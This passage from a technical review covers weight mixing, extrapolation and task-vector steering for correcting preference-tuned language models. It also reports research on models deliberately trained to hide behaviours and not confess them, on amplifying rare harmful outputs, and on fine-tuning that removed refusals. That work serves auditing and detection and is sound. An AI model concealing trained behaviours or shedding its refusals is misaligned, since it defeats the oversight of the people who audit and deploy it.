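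Some behaviours may change unevenly along the path even when the loss stays low. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and ran several benchmarks at each step. One was IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. For linear mixtures of Qwen2.5-7B, the IFEval score was 43% at λ = 0.3, 27% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.6. Accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks stayed at about 55% throughout. Spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line, produced no such dips. The two methods should give almost identical weights here, so the dips may be an artefact of the evaluation. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an untested λ performs like its neighbours.

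### Recovering lost skills and reducing drift

The early experiments used mixing to recover abilities that tuning had damaged. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied supervised fine-tuning to OpenLLaMA-3B and then tuned it for helpfulness and harmlessness. They did this second step mainly by sampling several replies to each prompt and training on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, a loss known as the alignment tax.

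Lin and colleagues compared mixing with early stopping, penalties on the size of the weight change, low-rank adapters and distillation from the SFT model. All of them reduced the alignment tax but also lost some reward, and mixing gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three types of benchmark, even when the replayed data was four times the size of the tuning data.

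They recommended λ = 0.2, which discards four-fifths of what tuning changed. They then let λ vary by layer, keeping the average at 0.2, and applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral model tuned with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an automated judge, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. A Gemma-based Zephyr gained 0.2 points in win rate and 1.3 in reading comprehension. These gains suggest that DPO had moved both models further than was useful. The comparison doesn't include the SFT models' win rates, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's improvement the mixtures kept.

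In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made weight mixing part of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemma 7B. They trained two policies separately, merged them by spherical interpolation and then moved the merged model back toward its starting point. The next round started from the version with λ = 0.3. They found that moving back reduced the KL divergence from the SFT model proportionally more than it reduced the reward.

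The logit approximation explains this. Close to the reference, the expected reward rises in proportion to λ, while the KL divergence rises with λ². In the three-reply example from the first section, λ = 0.5 keeps 58% of the gain in average implicit reward but only 32% of the KL divergence. The first steps back from the tuned model therefore reduce total drift by a larger share than they reduce the reward gain, though they may not be as efficient at removing a particular habit.

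Ramé and colleagues also found that mixtures from long training runs had higher reward at a given KL divergence than checkpoints saved during training. Moving a finished model's weights back toward the reference can therefore work better than stopping training earlier, although some of the advantage probably came from merging two policies first. Reward here is the score from the reward model used in training, so if that model favoured flattery, a mixture that kept more flattery would score better.

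Later work used the same step to choose the starting point for a new round of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that continuing from the fully tuned policy is risky if later rounds cannot unlearn undesirable behaviour.

### Going past the reference with negative λ

λ can also be negative. The formula then subtracts Δ from the reference model, which should reverse the learned preference. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, using "alignment vector" as their name for Δ. They had another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, write questions about medicine, finance and law, each with an expert answer, a generic answer and a polite refusal to advise. A separate DPO run for each field taught Mistral to prefer expert answers to generic ones and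 generic ones to refusals.

The table shows the results of varying λ for the medical vector. Each cell gives the share of test questions for which the model assigned that type of answer the highest average log-probability.

| λ (medical vector) | Expert, medical | Generic, medical | Refusal, medical | Refusal, finance | Refusal, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
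| −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% | 1% | 10% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% | 77% | 74% |

Negative values reversed the ranking, and the model passed through a mostly generic stage on the way. GPT-4's ratings of the generated answers showed the same progression, though apparently on a small sample. Half of Δ was enough to bring the expert preference close to its maximum.

The last two columns show that the correction was poorly targeted. Shahriar and colleagues trained this vector only on medical questions, yet at λ = −1.2 the model also preferred to refuse questions about finance and law. Its preference for helpful replies on a general test fell from 60% to 49%. Apparently, DPO on the medical data had taught the model to prefer detailed answers in general. When the researchers combined the three vectors with separate coefficients, they made the intended type of answer the most common in each field for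 22 of 27 combinations, but often by small margins. In one case, the model preferred refusals for 46% of medical questions and 42% of financial ones. Training directly for that combination achieved 99% or more on both.

Reversal also failed for safety. A vector trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies raised the model's preference for safe ones from 53% to 93% at λ = 1, but large negative values of λ gave inconsistent scores and never made the model fully unsafe.

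The results were more encouraging when the researchers added the medical vector to a copy of Mistral that had already had safety training. Moving λ from −1 to 1 changed the preference for expert medical answers by 81 percentage points and the safety preference by at most 11. Evidently, preferences learned in separate runs can be nearly independent in the weights. A developer correcting an ordinary tuned model rarely has this advantage, because the model learned all its preferences in one run, which produced a single Δ.

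### Do wanted and unwanted preferences fade together?

If the logit approximation held exactly, λ would shrink every learned margin by the same factor. In the three-reply example, setting λ = 0.8 removes 15% of the added flattery but also removes 20% of the wanted margin between the helpful and curt replies.

Behaviours can still weaken by different amounts, because their rates do not change in proportion to their log-odds. Suppose a behaviour's log-odds are $a$ in the reference model and $a + d$ in the tuned one. Its rate in the mixture is then about $\sigma(a + \lambda d)$. Imagine that tuning raised refusals of dangerous requests from 12% to 99.8% (log-odds of −2 and 6) and flattery from 27% to 73% (−1 and 1). At λ = 0.5, flattery drops to 50%, which removes half of the increase, while refusals drop only to 88%. If tuning had raised refusals only to 88%, the same λ would bring them down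 to 50%. Mixing is therefore most promising when tuning taught the wanted behaviour strongly and the unwanted one only weakly.

Hu and colleagues' benchmark results show how unevenly the effects of instruction tuning fade in practice. Each cell in the table gives the share of the effect that disappears at λ = 0.9, calculated from their scores for the pretrained model, the spherical mixture and the instruction-tuned model. If all the effects faded in proportion, every cell would be 10%.

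| Effect of instruction tuning | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher safety score on ToxiGen | 65% | 110% | not tested |
| Better instruction following (IFEval) | 2% | 35% | 52% |
| Better results on hard maths problems | 2% | 50% | 33% |
| Overconfidence on exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 20% | 45% | 96% |

Of these four effects, only the last is unwanted. For Llama, removing a tenth of Δ eliminated nearly all the added overconfidence but also half the gain in instruction following. For Gemma, the same change eliminated a fifth of the overconfidence and barely reduced instruction following or maths, but the score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, fell from 86.4 to 58.2. A developer who tested only instruction following and maths would have thought this mixture nearly harmless. The order in which effects fade also differs between models, so a value of λ that suits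 one model is not a safe default for another.

Hu and colleagues are more optimistic. They stress that some mixtures are more accurate than either of the models being mixed, and they suggest λ = 0.5 as a simple default. At that setting, Gemma-3-12B scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned one. But its IFEval score fell from 77% to 48%, which is hard to accept in a chat assistant.

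They also argue that mixing adds no new risk, since the pretrained models are already public and no mixture is less safe than those models. Their results don't quite support the second claim, because all nine Qwen mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. The first claim is little reassurance to a company that plans to deploy the mixture to customers, since the relevant comparison there is with the tuned model. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed along the path.

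These figures probably overstate the danger of undoing DPO alone, because the logit approximation gets worse as Δ grows. Hu and colleagues' Δ is the difference between a pretrained model and a finished assistant, so it includes supervised fine-tuning and is likely much larger than the change from an SFT checkpoint to a DPO one.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a test that started closer to the tuned model. Training a checkpoint on rewards from a judge model had damaged its ability to answer questions by extracting text from a passage. Mixing its weights equally with its parent's recovered 41% of the loss on average, close to the 50% expected if the loss shrank in proportion to the checkpoint's share of the mix. Recovery ranged from 21% on one benchmark of Indian languages to 66% on an English one. Distillation recovered 84%, but it required further training and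 lost more of the gains from the judge's rewards.

None of these studies measured padding or flattery while varying λ between an SFT model and its DPO successor. The evidence for unequal fading comes from skills, calibration and safety scores. A developer would have to measure whether flattery fades faster than helpfulness in each model.

### Separate coefficients for layers and training stages

Giving each part of the network its own λ can improve targeting. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and moved one block at a time back toward the SFT model. Moving the first eight layers back raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same pattern appeared in models tuned with DPO. Moving the later blocks back gave less favourable trade-offs.

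They attribute this to the early layers, which compute features, such as word meanings, that serve every task. In a simplified mathematical model where each feature sometimes fails, averaging two networks that rely on different features makes it less likely that all the useful features fail together. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar, and tasks look most alike in the early layers. The proof is for a one-layer classifier, so it is only a plausible analogy for a transformer.

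They then searched for three coefficients, one for each block, that maximised reward while keeping their average fixed. The result consistently beat a single λ. Six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the search began to overfit the reward. A search that maximises reward will preserve any behaviour the reward model scores highly, so this method does not yet target a particular habit. A developer could instead search for the coefficients that reduce flattery most while keeping a wanted margin above some minimum, but with only three numbers to adjust there may be no good solution.

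Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, went further and set λ to 0 in one continuous run of layers and to 1 everywhere else. They wanted to correct the tendency of post-trained models to give nearly the same poem or joke every time. To choose the layers, they asked the model for random digits and letters within a given range. This takes about 30 minutes to an hour on one GPU, depending on the model, because they could measure the variety and validity of the answers directly from the next-token probabilities. They picked the run of layers that gave the most variety while keeping at least 90% of the post-trained model's validity.

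The runs of layers they chose began at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 17 in Gemma-2-9B, counting from zero. On creative writing, restoring these layers to their pretrained weights increased variety by 42.5% on average and reduced judged quality by 2.1%. A single λ, which they tuned on the same digit-and-letter task, did worse on both measures, increasing variety by 27.3% and reducing quality by 6.0%.

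The choice of layers mattered. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network did little, and restoring the last layers sometimes hurt accuracy, most of all in Qwen. The Qwen result is puzzling because that model has 28 layers and the chosen run, 12 to 27, is already the last 16. Restoring middle layers succeeded even though Chaudhury found that patching the base model's activations into a tuned model hardly changed its preferences. Chaudhury replaced one layer at a time, while Zhang and colleagues replaced at least six in a row, which leaves fewer layers to rebuild the behaviour.

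Lin and colleagues got their best results by moving the early layers back, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the early layers made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues were trying to restore lost skills and Zhang and colleagues to reduce repetitiveness, so which layers to move probably depends on the problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that the small loss of quality was concentrated in poems and stories and did not appear in mathematical reasoning. They suggest that restoring the layers removed some learned preferences about style. If so, even this more selective correction weakened preferences it was not meant to change.

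Extra coefficients make the search slower. Shahriar and colleagues needed about a minute to evaluate one setting. At that speed, testing 21 values of a single λ takes 21 minutes, but testing all combinations of 21 values for three coefficients takes about 155 hours. A quick test such as Zhang and colleagues' random digits saves much of this time, provided that it predicts the habit being corrected.

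Coefficients can also follow the stages of training. The developers of *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adapted a model to Wolof by supervised fine-tuning and then ran DPO on OLMo 3's preference pairs. They merged the original, SFT and DPO checkpoints, and their sweep favoured equal weights of one third. If $s$ is the change made by supervised fine-tuning and $d$ the further change made by DPO, the merged model is

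$$\tfrac{1}{3}\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}(\theta_0 + s) + \tfrac{1}{3}(\theta_0 + s + d) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}d$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model. The merge keeps two thirds of what supervised fine-tuning changed but only one third of what DPO changed. A developer who has all three checkpoints can thus reduce the effects of preference tuning sharply and give up less of the instruction following that came from supervised fine-tuning. With only the first and last checkpoints, a single λ has to cut both by the same proportion.

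## Extrapolating the weights beyond the tuned model

A value of λ below 1 suits a model that learned too much from its preference pairs. Other models learn too little, perhaps because the run was short or the developers tuned cautiously. For these, the mixing formula suggests a λ above 1, which continues past the tuned model in the direction that tuning took. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this method ExPO and write it as

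$$\theta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\Delta, \qquad \lambda = 1 + \alpha$$

With α = 0.5, the developer adds another half of the learned change to the tuned model's weights. Like mixing, this needs no training. To choose α, the developer generates replies at several values and scores them. One 24 GB GPU is enough to do this for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why a longer step can help

Suppose that some function Ω(θ) measures how well a model matches human preferences. For a small enough step,

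$$\Omega(\theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\Delta) \approx \Omega(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) + \alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_{\text{tuned}})\cdot\Delta$$

The step helps if the last term is positive, which means that Ω was still rising along Δ when training ended. Zheng and colleagues expect this because the KL penalty holds the model close to its reference, and because labels on whole replies give only a sparse, noisy signal about what people want.

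The first reason is also a reason for caution. By the logit approximation, λ = 1.5 has roughly the same effect as cutting β by a third, so extrapolation weakens the constraint that keeps the model where the learned reward is reliable. The argument works only while Δ, which comes from what the labels rewarded, agrees with Ω, which stands for what people want.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, conclude that a developer should extrapolate if the loss still falls along Δ at the tuned model and interpolate if it rises, so neither is better in general. The choice depends on which loss the developer measures, since helpfulness may still be improving at λ = 1 when arithmetic is already getting worse. *EpiCoDe* (2025) also relies on the loss still falling at the tuned model, and justifies this by assuming that language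 models are usually undertrained and that α is far below 1.

### Results on twelve public models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models, tuned by DPO or reinforcement learning, whose developers had also released the SFT checkpoints. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one whose replies scored highest with a separate reward model. They then ran AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 to judge the models' replies against GPT-4's. It reports a win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if reply length did not affect the judge's preferences. The table gives the results for five of the models, with their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

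| Model | α | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-beta | 0.1 | 10.2% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 14.0% | 11.4 → 27.3 |
| starling-7b-beta | 0.5 | 26.6% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 26.4% | 66.6 → 65.7 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 0.3 | 29.2% → 32.7% | 36.0% → 37.8% | 67.3 → 59.6 |
| internlm2-20b | 0.5 | 36.1% → 46.2% | 24.9% → 27.2% | 61.3 → 62.8 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 0.5 | 15.4% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% | 62.6 → 59.4 |

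Extrapolation raised both the raw and length-controlled win rates of all twelve models. The largest length-controlled gain was 4.5 points, for tulu-2-dpo-70b. But the raw gain was larger than the length-controlled gain for every model, averaging 4.4 points against 2.1. The gap was largest for internlm2-20b, which gained 10.1 points before the length adjustment and 2.4 after it. Much of the judge's preference for the extrapolated models was probably due to their longer responses.

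Seven of the twelve models did best at α = 0.5, the largest value tested, so their optimum may lie further out. The model zephyr-7b-beta did best at 0.1, the smallest. Lin and colleagues raised the same model's win rate by 1.2 points by discarding about four-fifths of Δ, while adding a tenth of Δ raised it by 0.9. Both results can be true if the model's quality varies little along this line, or if differences of a point are mostly noise. The search included no λ of 1 or below, so it could not have found that moving back was better.

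The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly for most models, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that ExPO generally leaves basic ability intact. Some individual scores changed much more. Half of the models got worse at GSM8K, and llama3-8b-iter lost 7.7 points. The two Zephyr models more than doubled their very low scores, which may have more to do with answer format than with arithmetic.

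### Undertrained models gain the most

If extrapolation works by continuing the changes that training began, it should help most when training stopped early. Zheng and colleagues tested this by running DPO from one SFT model on different shares of UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. The SFT model had a win rate of 4.7%, or 8.7% with length control.

| Share of pairs used | Chosen α | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
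|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5.0% → 11.5% | 9.1% → 14.7% |
| 10% | 8 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

The model tuned on 5% of the pairs had taken only about 24 optimisation steps and barely moved from the SFT model. Multiplying that small change by 26 recovered most of the benefit of the full run. After extrapolation, the model tuned on 20% of the pairs did better than the model tuned on all of them, whether or not the latter was also extrapolated. The published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), presents ExPO mainly as a way to save training compute, and reports that it can make a DPO model trained for 20% of the steps outperform the fully trained one.

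The extrapolated models had a small advantage because the researchers used 1,000 extra prompts to choose α. To check whether this mattered, they trained the original models on the preference pairs for those prompts. That raised the 20% model's reward score by 0.09, while extrapolation raised it by 1.71.

The choice of judge is a stronger caveat, because GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and a version of GPT-4 graded the results. The table shows that extrapolation brings a model closer to GPT-4's preferences, but it is weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

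### Extrapolation amplifies length bias

The chosen replies in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. DPO readily learns this difference. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that, across 1,000 random pairs, the loss was larger where the chosen reply was longer, so training concentrates on those pairs. ExPO multiplies all of Δ, including any preference for length it contains.

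Zheng and colleagues saw this most clearly in the model tuned on 40% of the data. Even a very small α made its replies much longer, while the reward soon stopped improving. Raising the learning rate or the number of epochs for the 20% model had a similar effect. The model scored better before extrapolation, but it gained less from extrapolation and became long-winded at small values of α. Zheng and colleagues suggest that with longer or more aggressive training, the model learns length as a shortcut, which then becomes part of Δ.

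The win rates partly fit this. Before extrapolation, length control raised every model's score. Afterwards it lowered the scores of the 10%, 20% and 40% models, as expected if length was now raising their raw win rates. But it still raised the score of the model tuned on all the data, which should have had the most opportunity to learn the shortcut. Extrapolation also raised that model's length-controlled win rate by more than the 40% model's, although it raised its raw win rate by less (3.3 points against 5.6). The order of these gains may be partly due to chance, since there appears to be only one run for each share of the data.

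Correcting a model with a single α strengthens preferences that should not have been learned along with those that were learned too weakly. In the three-reply example, λ = 1.5 raises the helpful reply from 50% to 54% and the flattering one from 35% to 39%, while the curt one becomes less likely. Because tuning had multiplied flattery's probability by slightly more than helpfulness's (1.75 against 1.67), flattery becomes the most common reply once λ passes about 8.

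Extrapolation can be a worse trade when the wanted preference is already near its ceiling. In the earlier case, tuning raised refusals of dangerous requests to 99.8% and flattery to 73%. At λ = 1.5, refusals have almost no room left to rise, but flattery climbs to 88%. Extrapolation therefore makes sense when the wanted preference is still weak and the unwanted one is either absent or already near its ceiling. A λ above 1 is unsuitable for correcting a model that pads or flatters.

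Strengthening a safety behaviour can have side effects too. *MixAT* (2025) trained low-rank adapters to make Zephyr-7B resist adversarial prompts, then scaled the adapters from 0 to 1.5 times their trained size. As the scale rose, attacks succeeded less often, but the model gradually became less useful on ordinary tasks. These adapters came from adversarial training, not DPO, but the scaling method is the same.

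*Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) groups ExPO with methods that extend a line through saved checkpoints and take no corrective step afterward. ExPO keeps to one direction, whereas ordinary training computes a new gradient after each update and can change direction when the current one stops helping.

### Pairs of checkpoints that do not work

ExPO requires the second checkpoint to come from preference-tuning the first. Zheng and colleagues tried four other pairings, and none produced a better model.

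Extrapolating from the Mistral 7B base model through its SFT version made the model worse. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate demonstrations, so Δ mostly reflects a change in format and style. The training doesn't compare better replies with worse ones, so there is no reason to expect quality to keep rising beyond the SFT weights.

Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned Mistral models built on different base models gave the worst result. It easily led to collapse, because no low-loss path connects their weights.

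Pairs of sibling models, such as two versions of OpenChat trained from the same base, did not collapse but did not improve either. Zheng and colleagues suspect that quality peaks somewhere between the two siblings and is already falling by the second. Simple algebra suggests another reason. If models A and B start from the same checkpoint and learn differences $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, extrapolating from A through B gives

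$$\theta_B + \alpha(\theta_B - \theta_A) = \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1+\alpha)\Delta_B - \alpha\Delta_A$$

Extrapolation leaves anything both models learned equally at the same strength as in B. It amplifies whatever only B learned, including unintended changes, and adds whatever only A learned with its sign reversed.

Models tuned from the same starting point can still have a loss barrier between them. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning. Most pairs of trained models had no barrier, but the loss rose sharply in the second half of the line leading to the DPO model. Yet that model solved the most GSM8K problems. It evidently could reach correct answers despite high loss on the reference answers, so a loss barrier alone is an unreliable sign of poor accuracy here.

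### Separate coefficients for separate preferences

Zheng and colleagues used one α for the whole network and left the search for separate values for different parts of the model to future work. Separate values are plausible because Lin and colleagues saw gains from using separate coefficients below 1, but a λ that is safe for a block of layers when moving back from the tuned model may not be safe when moving beyond it. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) instead inserts one extra layer near the input, which initially has no effect on the output, and confines preference learning to that layer. The developer then knows where the learned change is, but has to plan for this before tuning.

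Liu (2025), in *PEO*, gives each preference its own coefficient instead. One DPO run teaches helpfulness and another harmlessness, which yields two weight differences. Liu interpolates between the two models and then extrapolates, which amounts to

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + c_{\text{help}}\Delta_{\text{help}} + c_{\text{harm}}\Delta_{\text{harm}}$$

with coefficients that may add up to more than 1. On AlpacaEval prompts, this raised Llama-3-8B's helpfulness reward to 12.1, compared with 0.5 for the SFT model, 3.7 for DPO on helpfulness alone and 2.8 for plain interpolation. The harm score also improved there, from −11.0 under interpolation to −12.2 (lower is safer). On another set of prompts, Vicuna, it got slightly worse, moving from −15.5 to −15.0.

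A helpfulness gain more than three times that of a dedicated DPO run is hard to trust. The scores come from reward and cost models that were released with the training dataset and may share its biases, and extrapolation tends to exaggerate whatever earns good scores from them. For Mistral-7B the gain was far smaller, from 7.7 for the SFT model to 8.7. Like Shahriar and colleagues' vectors, the method also needs a separate tuning run for each preference, which rules it out for most finished models.

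### Exaggerating a habit in order to find it

Extrapolation amplifies unwanted habits along with wanted ones, which makes it useful for diagnosis. A developer can extrapolate to make the unwanted habits easier to spot, then correct them in the tuned model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) amplifies the difference between the next-token logits of the models before and after tuning, which approximates extrapolating the weights.

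Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful reply roughly once in 10,000 samples. Extrapolating the weights with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. In another of their experiments, a stage of reinforcement learning made OLMo 2 1B comply with a particular harmful request once in 100 attempts. After 5% of that stage, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the extrapolated model, with α = 20, complied once in 25. A developer could have used that result to catch the problem early and stop the run.

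Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited in *Diff Mining* (2026), has a section on this technique. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested a related form of amplification on 56 models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. It also tried reducing each matrix of weight changes to its strongest direction. Both methods beat earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but the weight-based method did little better than the baseline on models trained on chat transcripts. This is compatible with Altaf's finding that the strongest directions mostly reflect the training texts.

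Amplified samples show that a habit exists, but they overstate how common it is, as Goodfire warns. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, worked out how to get back to the true rate. They study failures that fine-tuning suppressed, so they amplify in the other direction, through the original model and out to negative λ. At a setting λ* where failures are common, they measure the failure rate $P$ and extrapolate its logarithm along a straight line:

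$$\log P(\lambda) \approx \log P(\lambda^*) + (\lambda - \lambda^*)\,s$$

Estimating the slope $s$ doesn't require a second measurement. It is the average rate at which the failing replies' log-probabilities change with λ, which can be computed from the two models' token probabilities. In the main example, a Qwen3-8B model had learned to write a secure comparison of secret tokens, and 2,000 ordinary samples typically contained no failures. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, enough to estimate both the rate and the slope.

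In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled samples for failures as rare as one in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The straight line is an observed pattern and can bend, so the researchers first use unlabelled samples to find a setting where it holds. For a rare habit that preference tuning added, a developer would instead extrapolate to λ above 1. The developer could use the same calculation to check whether a correction had made the habit rarer or had only pushed it below what ordinary sampling can detect.

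## Subtracting one behaviour's direction from the weights

Mixing and extrapolation scale all of Δ at once. To remove only flattery, a developer can instead fine-tune a copy of the model to flatter, record how its weights change and subtract that change.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this method with two formulas:

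$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

They called τ a task vector. A positive λ adds the behaviour to a model and a negative λ subtracts it.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, researchers fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting weight-change vector from the original model's weights. In a thousand samples, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments was less effective, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic at a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make toxic comments less likely, removed all toxic output but also destroyed the model's ability to write, raising perplexity above ten billion. A random vector of the same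 size changed nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

The same researchers also made an image classifier forget eight tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of equal size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, so that drop seems to come from changing the weights by that amount, whatever the direction.

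### Contrasting two copies

A copy trained on toxic comments also learns to write like an online commenter, and subtracting its task vector pushes the model away from all of that. A copy trained to flatter would similarly pick up the length, layout and subject matter of its training replies. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses a second copy to cancel these extras. The method, contrastive weight steering, has four steps:

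1. Ask the model simple questions, once under a system prompt that requests flattery and once under a system prompt that requests the opposite.
2. Delete the system prompts from the data and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using low-rank adapters. This gives the weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
3. Subtract to get the behaviour's direction, $w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$.
4. Set $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - k\,w$ and choose the strength $k$ by testing.

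Suppose fine-tuning changes the flattering copy by $s + p$ and the opposite copy by $s + q$, where $s$ is the change common to both runs. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $w = p - q$, so $s$ cancels.

In the three-reply example, suppose the flattering copy raises the flattering reply's log-probability score by 1.0 and the helpful reply's by 0.4, because both are full paragraphs and the curt reply is not. Subtracting enough of this plain vector to cancel tuning's boost to flattery removes only 56% of the added flattery, and also removes 13% of the learned preference for helpful over curt. If the opposite copy learns the same 0.4 boost for full paragraphs, the contrast cancels it. The correction then matches the ideally selective one from the first section, which removed 76% of the added flattery.

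In practice, the cancellation will be less complete. If the flattering answers are longer than the others, $w$ will contain a preference for length, and subtracting it will shorten replies. The two runs also differ by chance. Altaf found that DPO runs on the same pairs with different random seeds shared only part of their leading directions, so giving both copies the same questions, order and seed should help.

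Subtracting $w$ also moves the model towards the opposite behaviour, not a neutral point. If a developer uses harsh answers as the opposite of flattery, the model may become harsh.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, apply a similar contrast to writing style.

The correction needs two training runs, but they can be small. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for individual writing styles in 100 steps of 32 examples each. Two such runs would process 6,400 replies, less than 1% of the number in OLMo 2's preference data.

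### Tests on sycophancy and misalignment

Contrastive weight steering was compared with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. The version of activation steering tested was persona vectors, which also starts from contrasting answers. Both methods were built from the same narrow set of questions and tested on quite different ones.

On these unfamiliar sycophancy tests, activation steering was weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the model's conclusions as well as its tone. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that weight steering often achieved more control of this kind before general capabilities declined.

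Another experiment came closer to repairing a tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it with users who always suggested a wrong one. Subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced the agreement that fine-tuning had introduced while preserving gains on the task. The model had learned to agree through ordinary fine-tuning on a toy dataset, so a DPO model that learned flattery among many other preferences would be harder to correct.

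To induce misalignment, they added a direction for "evil" behaviour, then tested the model on multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. Activation steering carried over less well to direct answers than weight steering did. It also led to more answers that contradicted the model's reasoning when the model reasoned before answering. The answer format made a surprisingly large difference, which is a reason not to rely on any single comparison.

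They also fine-tuned a model on school maths problems so that it never refused, then asked it harmful questions phrased as maths problems. Editing the weights with a refusal direction learned from blatantly harmful requests restored some refusals, whereas activation steering with the same data did not. But mixing those refusals into the original fine-tuning data also generalised well, so a developer who can repeat the training may not need to edit the weights.

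The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were simple, that they compared weight steering with only one established activation method, persona vectors, and that they checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. Those tests would probably not detect if a model became colder or less willing to encourage people. However, the researchers made little effort to optimise weight steering, so better training data might improve it.

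### Why a weight edit can reach further

Changing a weight matrix by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W x$ to the layer's output for an input $x$. Basic activation steering adds the same vector every time, but $\Delta W x$ varies with the input, so a weight edit can strongly affect one prompt and barely affect another.

An experiment by Kunda and colleagues gives a rough comparison of weight editing and activation steering. They trained three models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, and used a classifier to check whether the outputs showed each requested style. Adding the task vectors to the weights produced the style 78.2% of the time, averaged over single styles and combinations. Five activation-steering methods, each acting on one layer, produced it between 12.9% and 30.3% of the time.

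They then turned each task vector into a steering vector by calculating how a small step along the task vector would change one layer's hidden states and averaging that change over many prompts. These steering vectors reached 42.6%, so using a better vector closed about 12 points of the 48-point gap. The other 36 points are lost because the method acts on only one layer and adds the same vector for every prompt. Steering more layers might recover some of them.

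The 12-point gain came almost entirely from Qwen2.5. On Gemma, the converted vectors scored 31.8%, compared with 31.3% for the best ordinary method. All these experiments added a style, and removing a habit a model already has may be harder.

### When one preference can change alone

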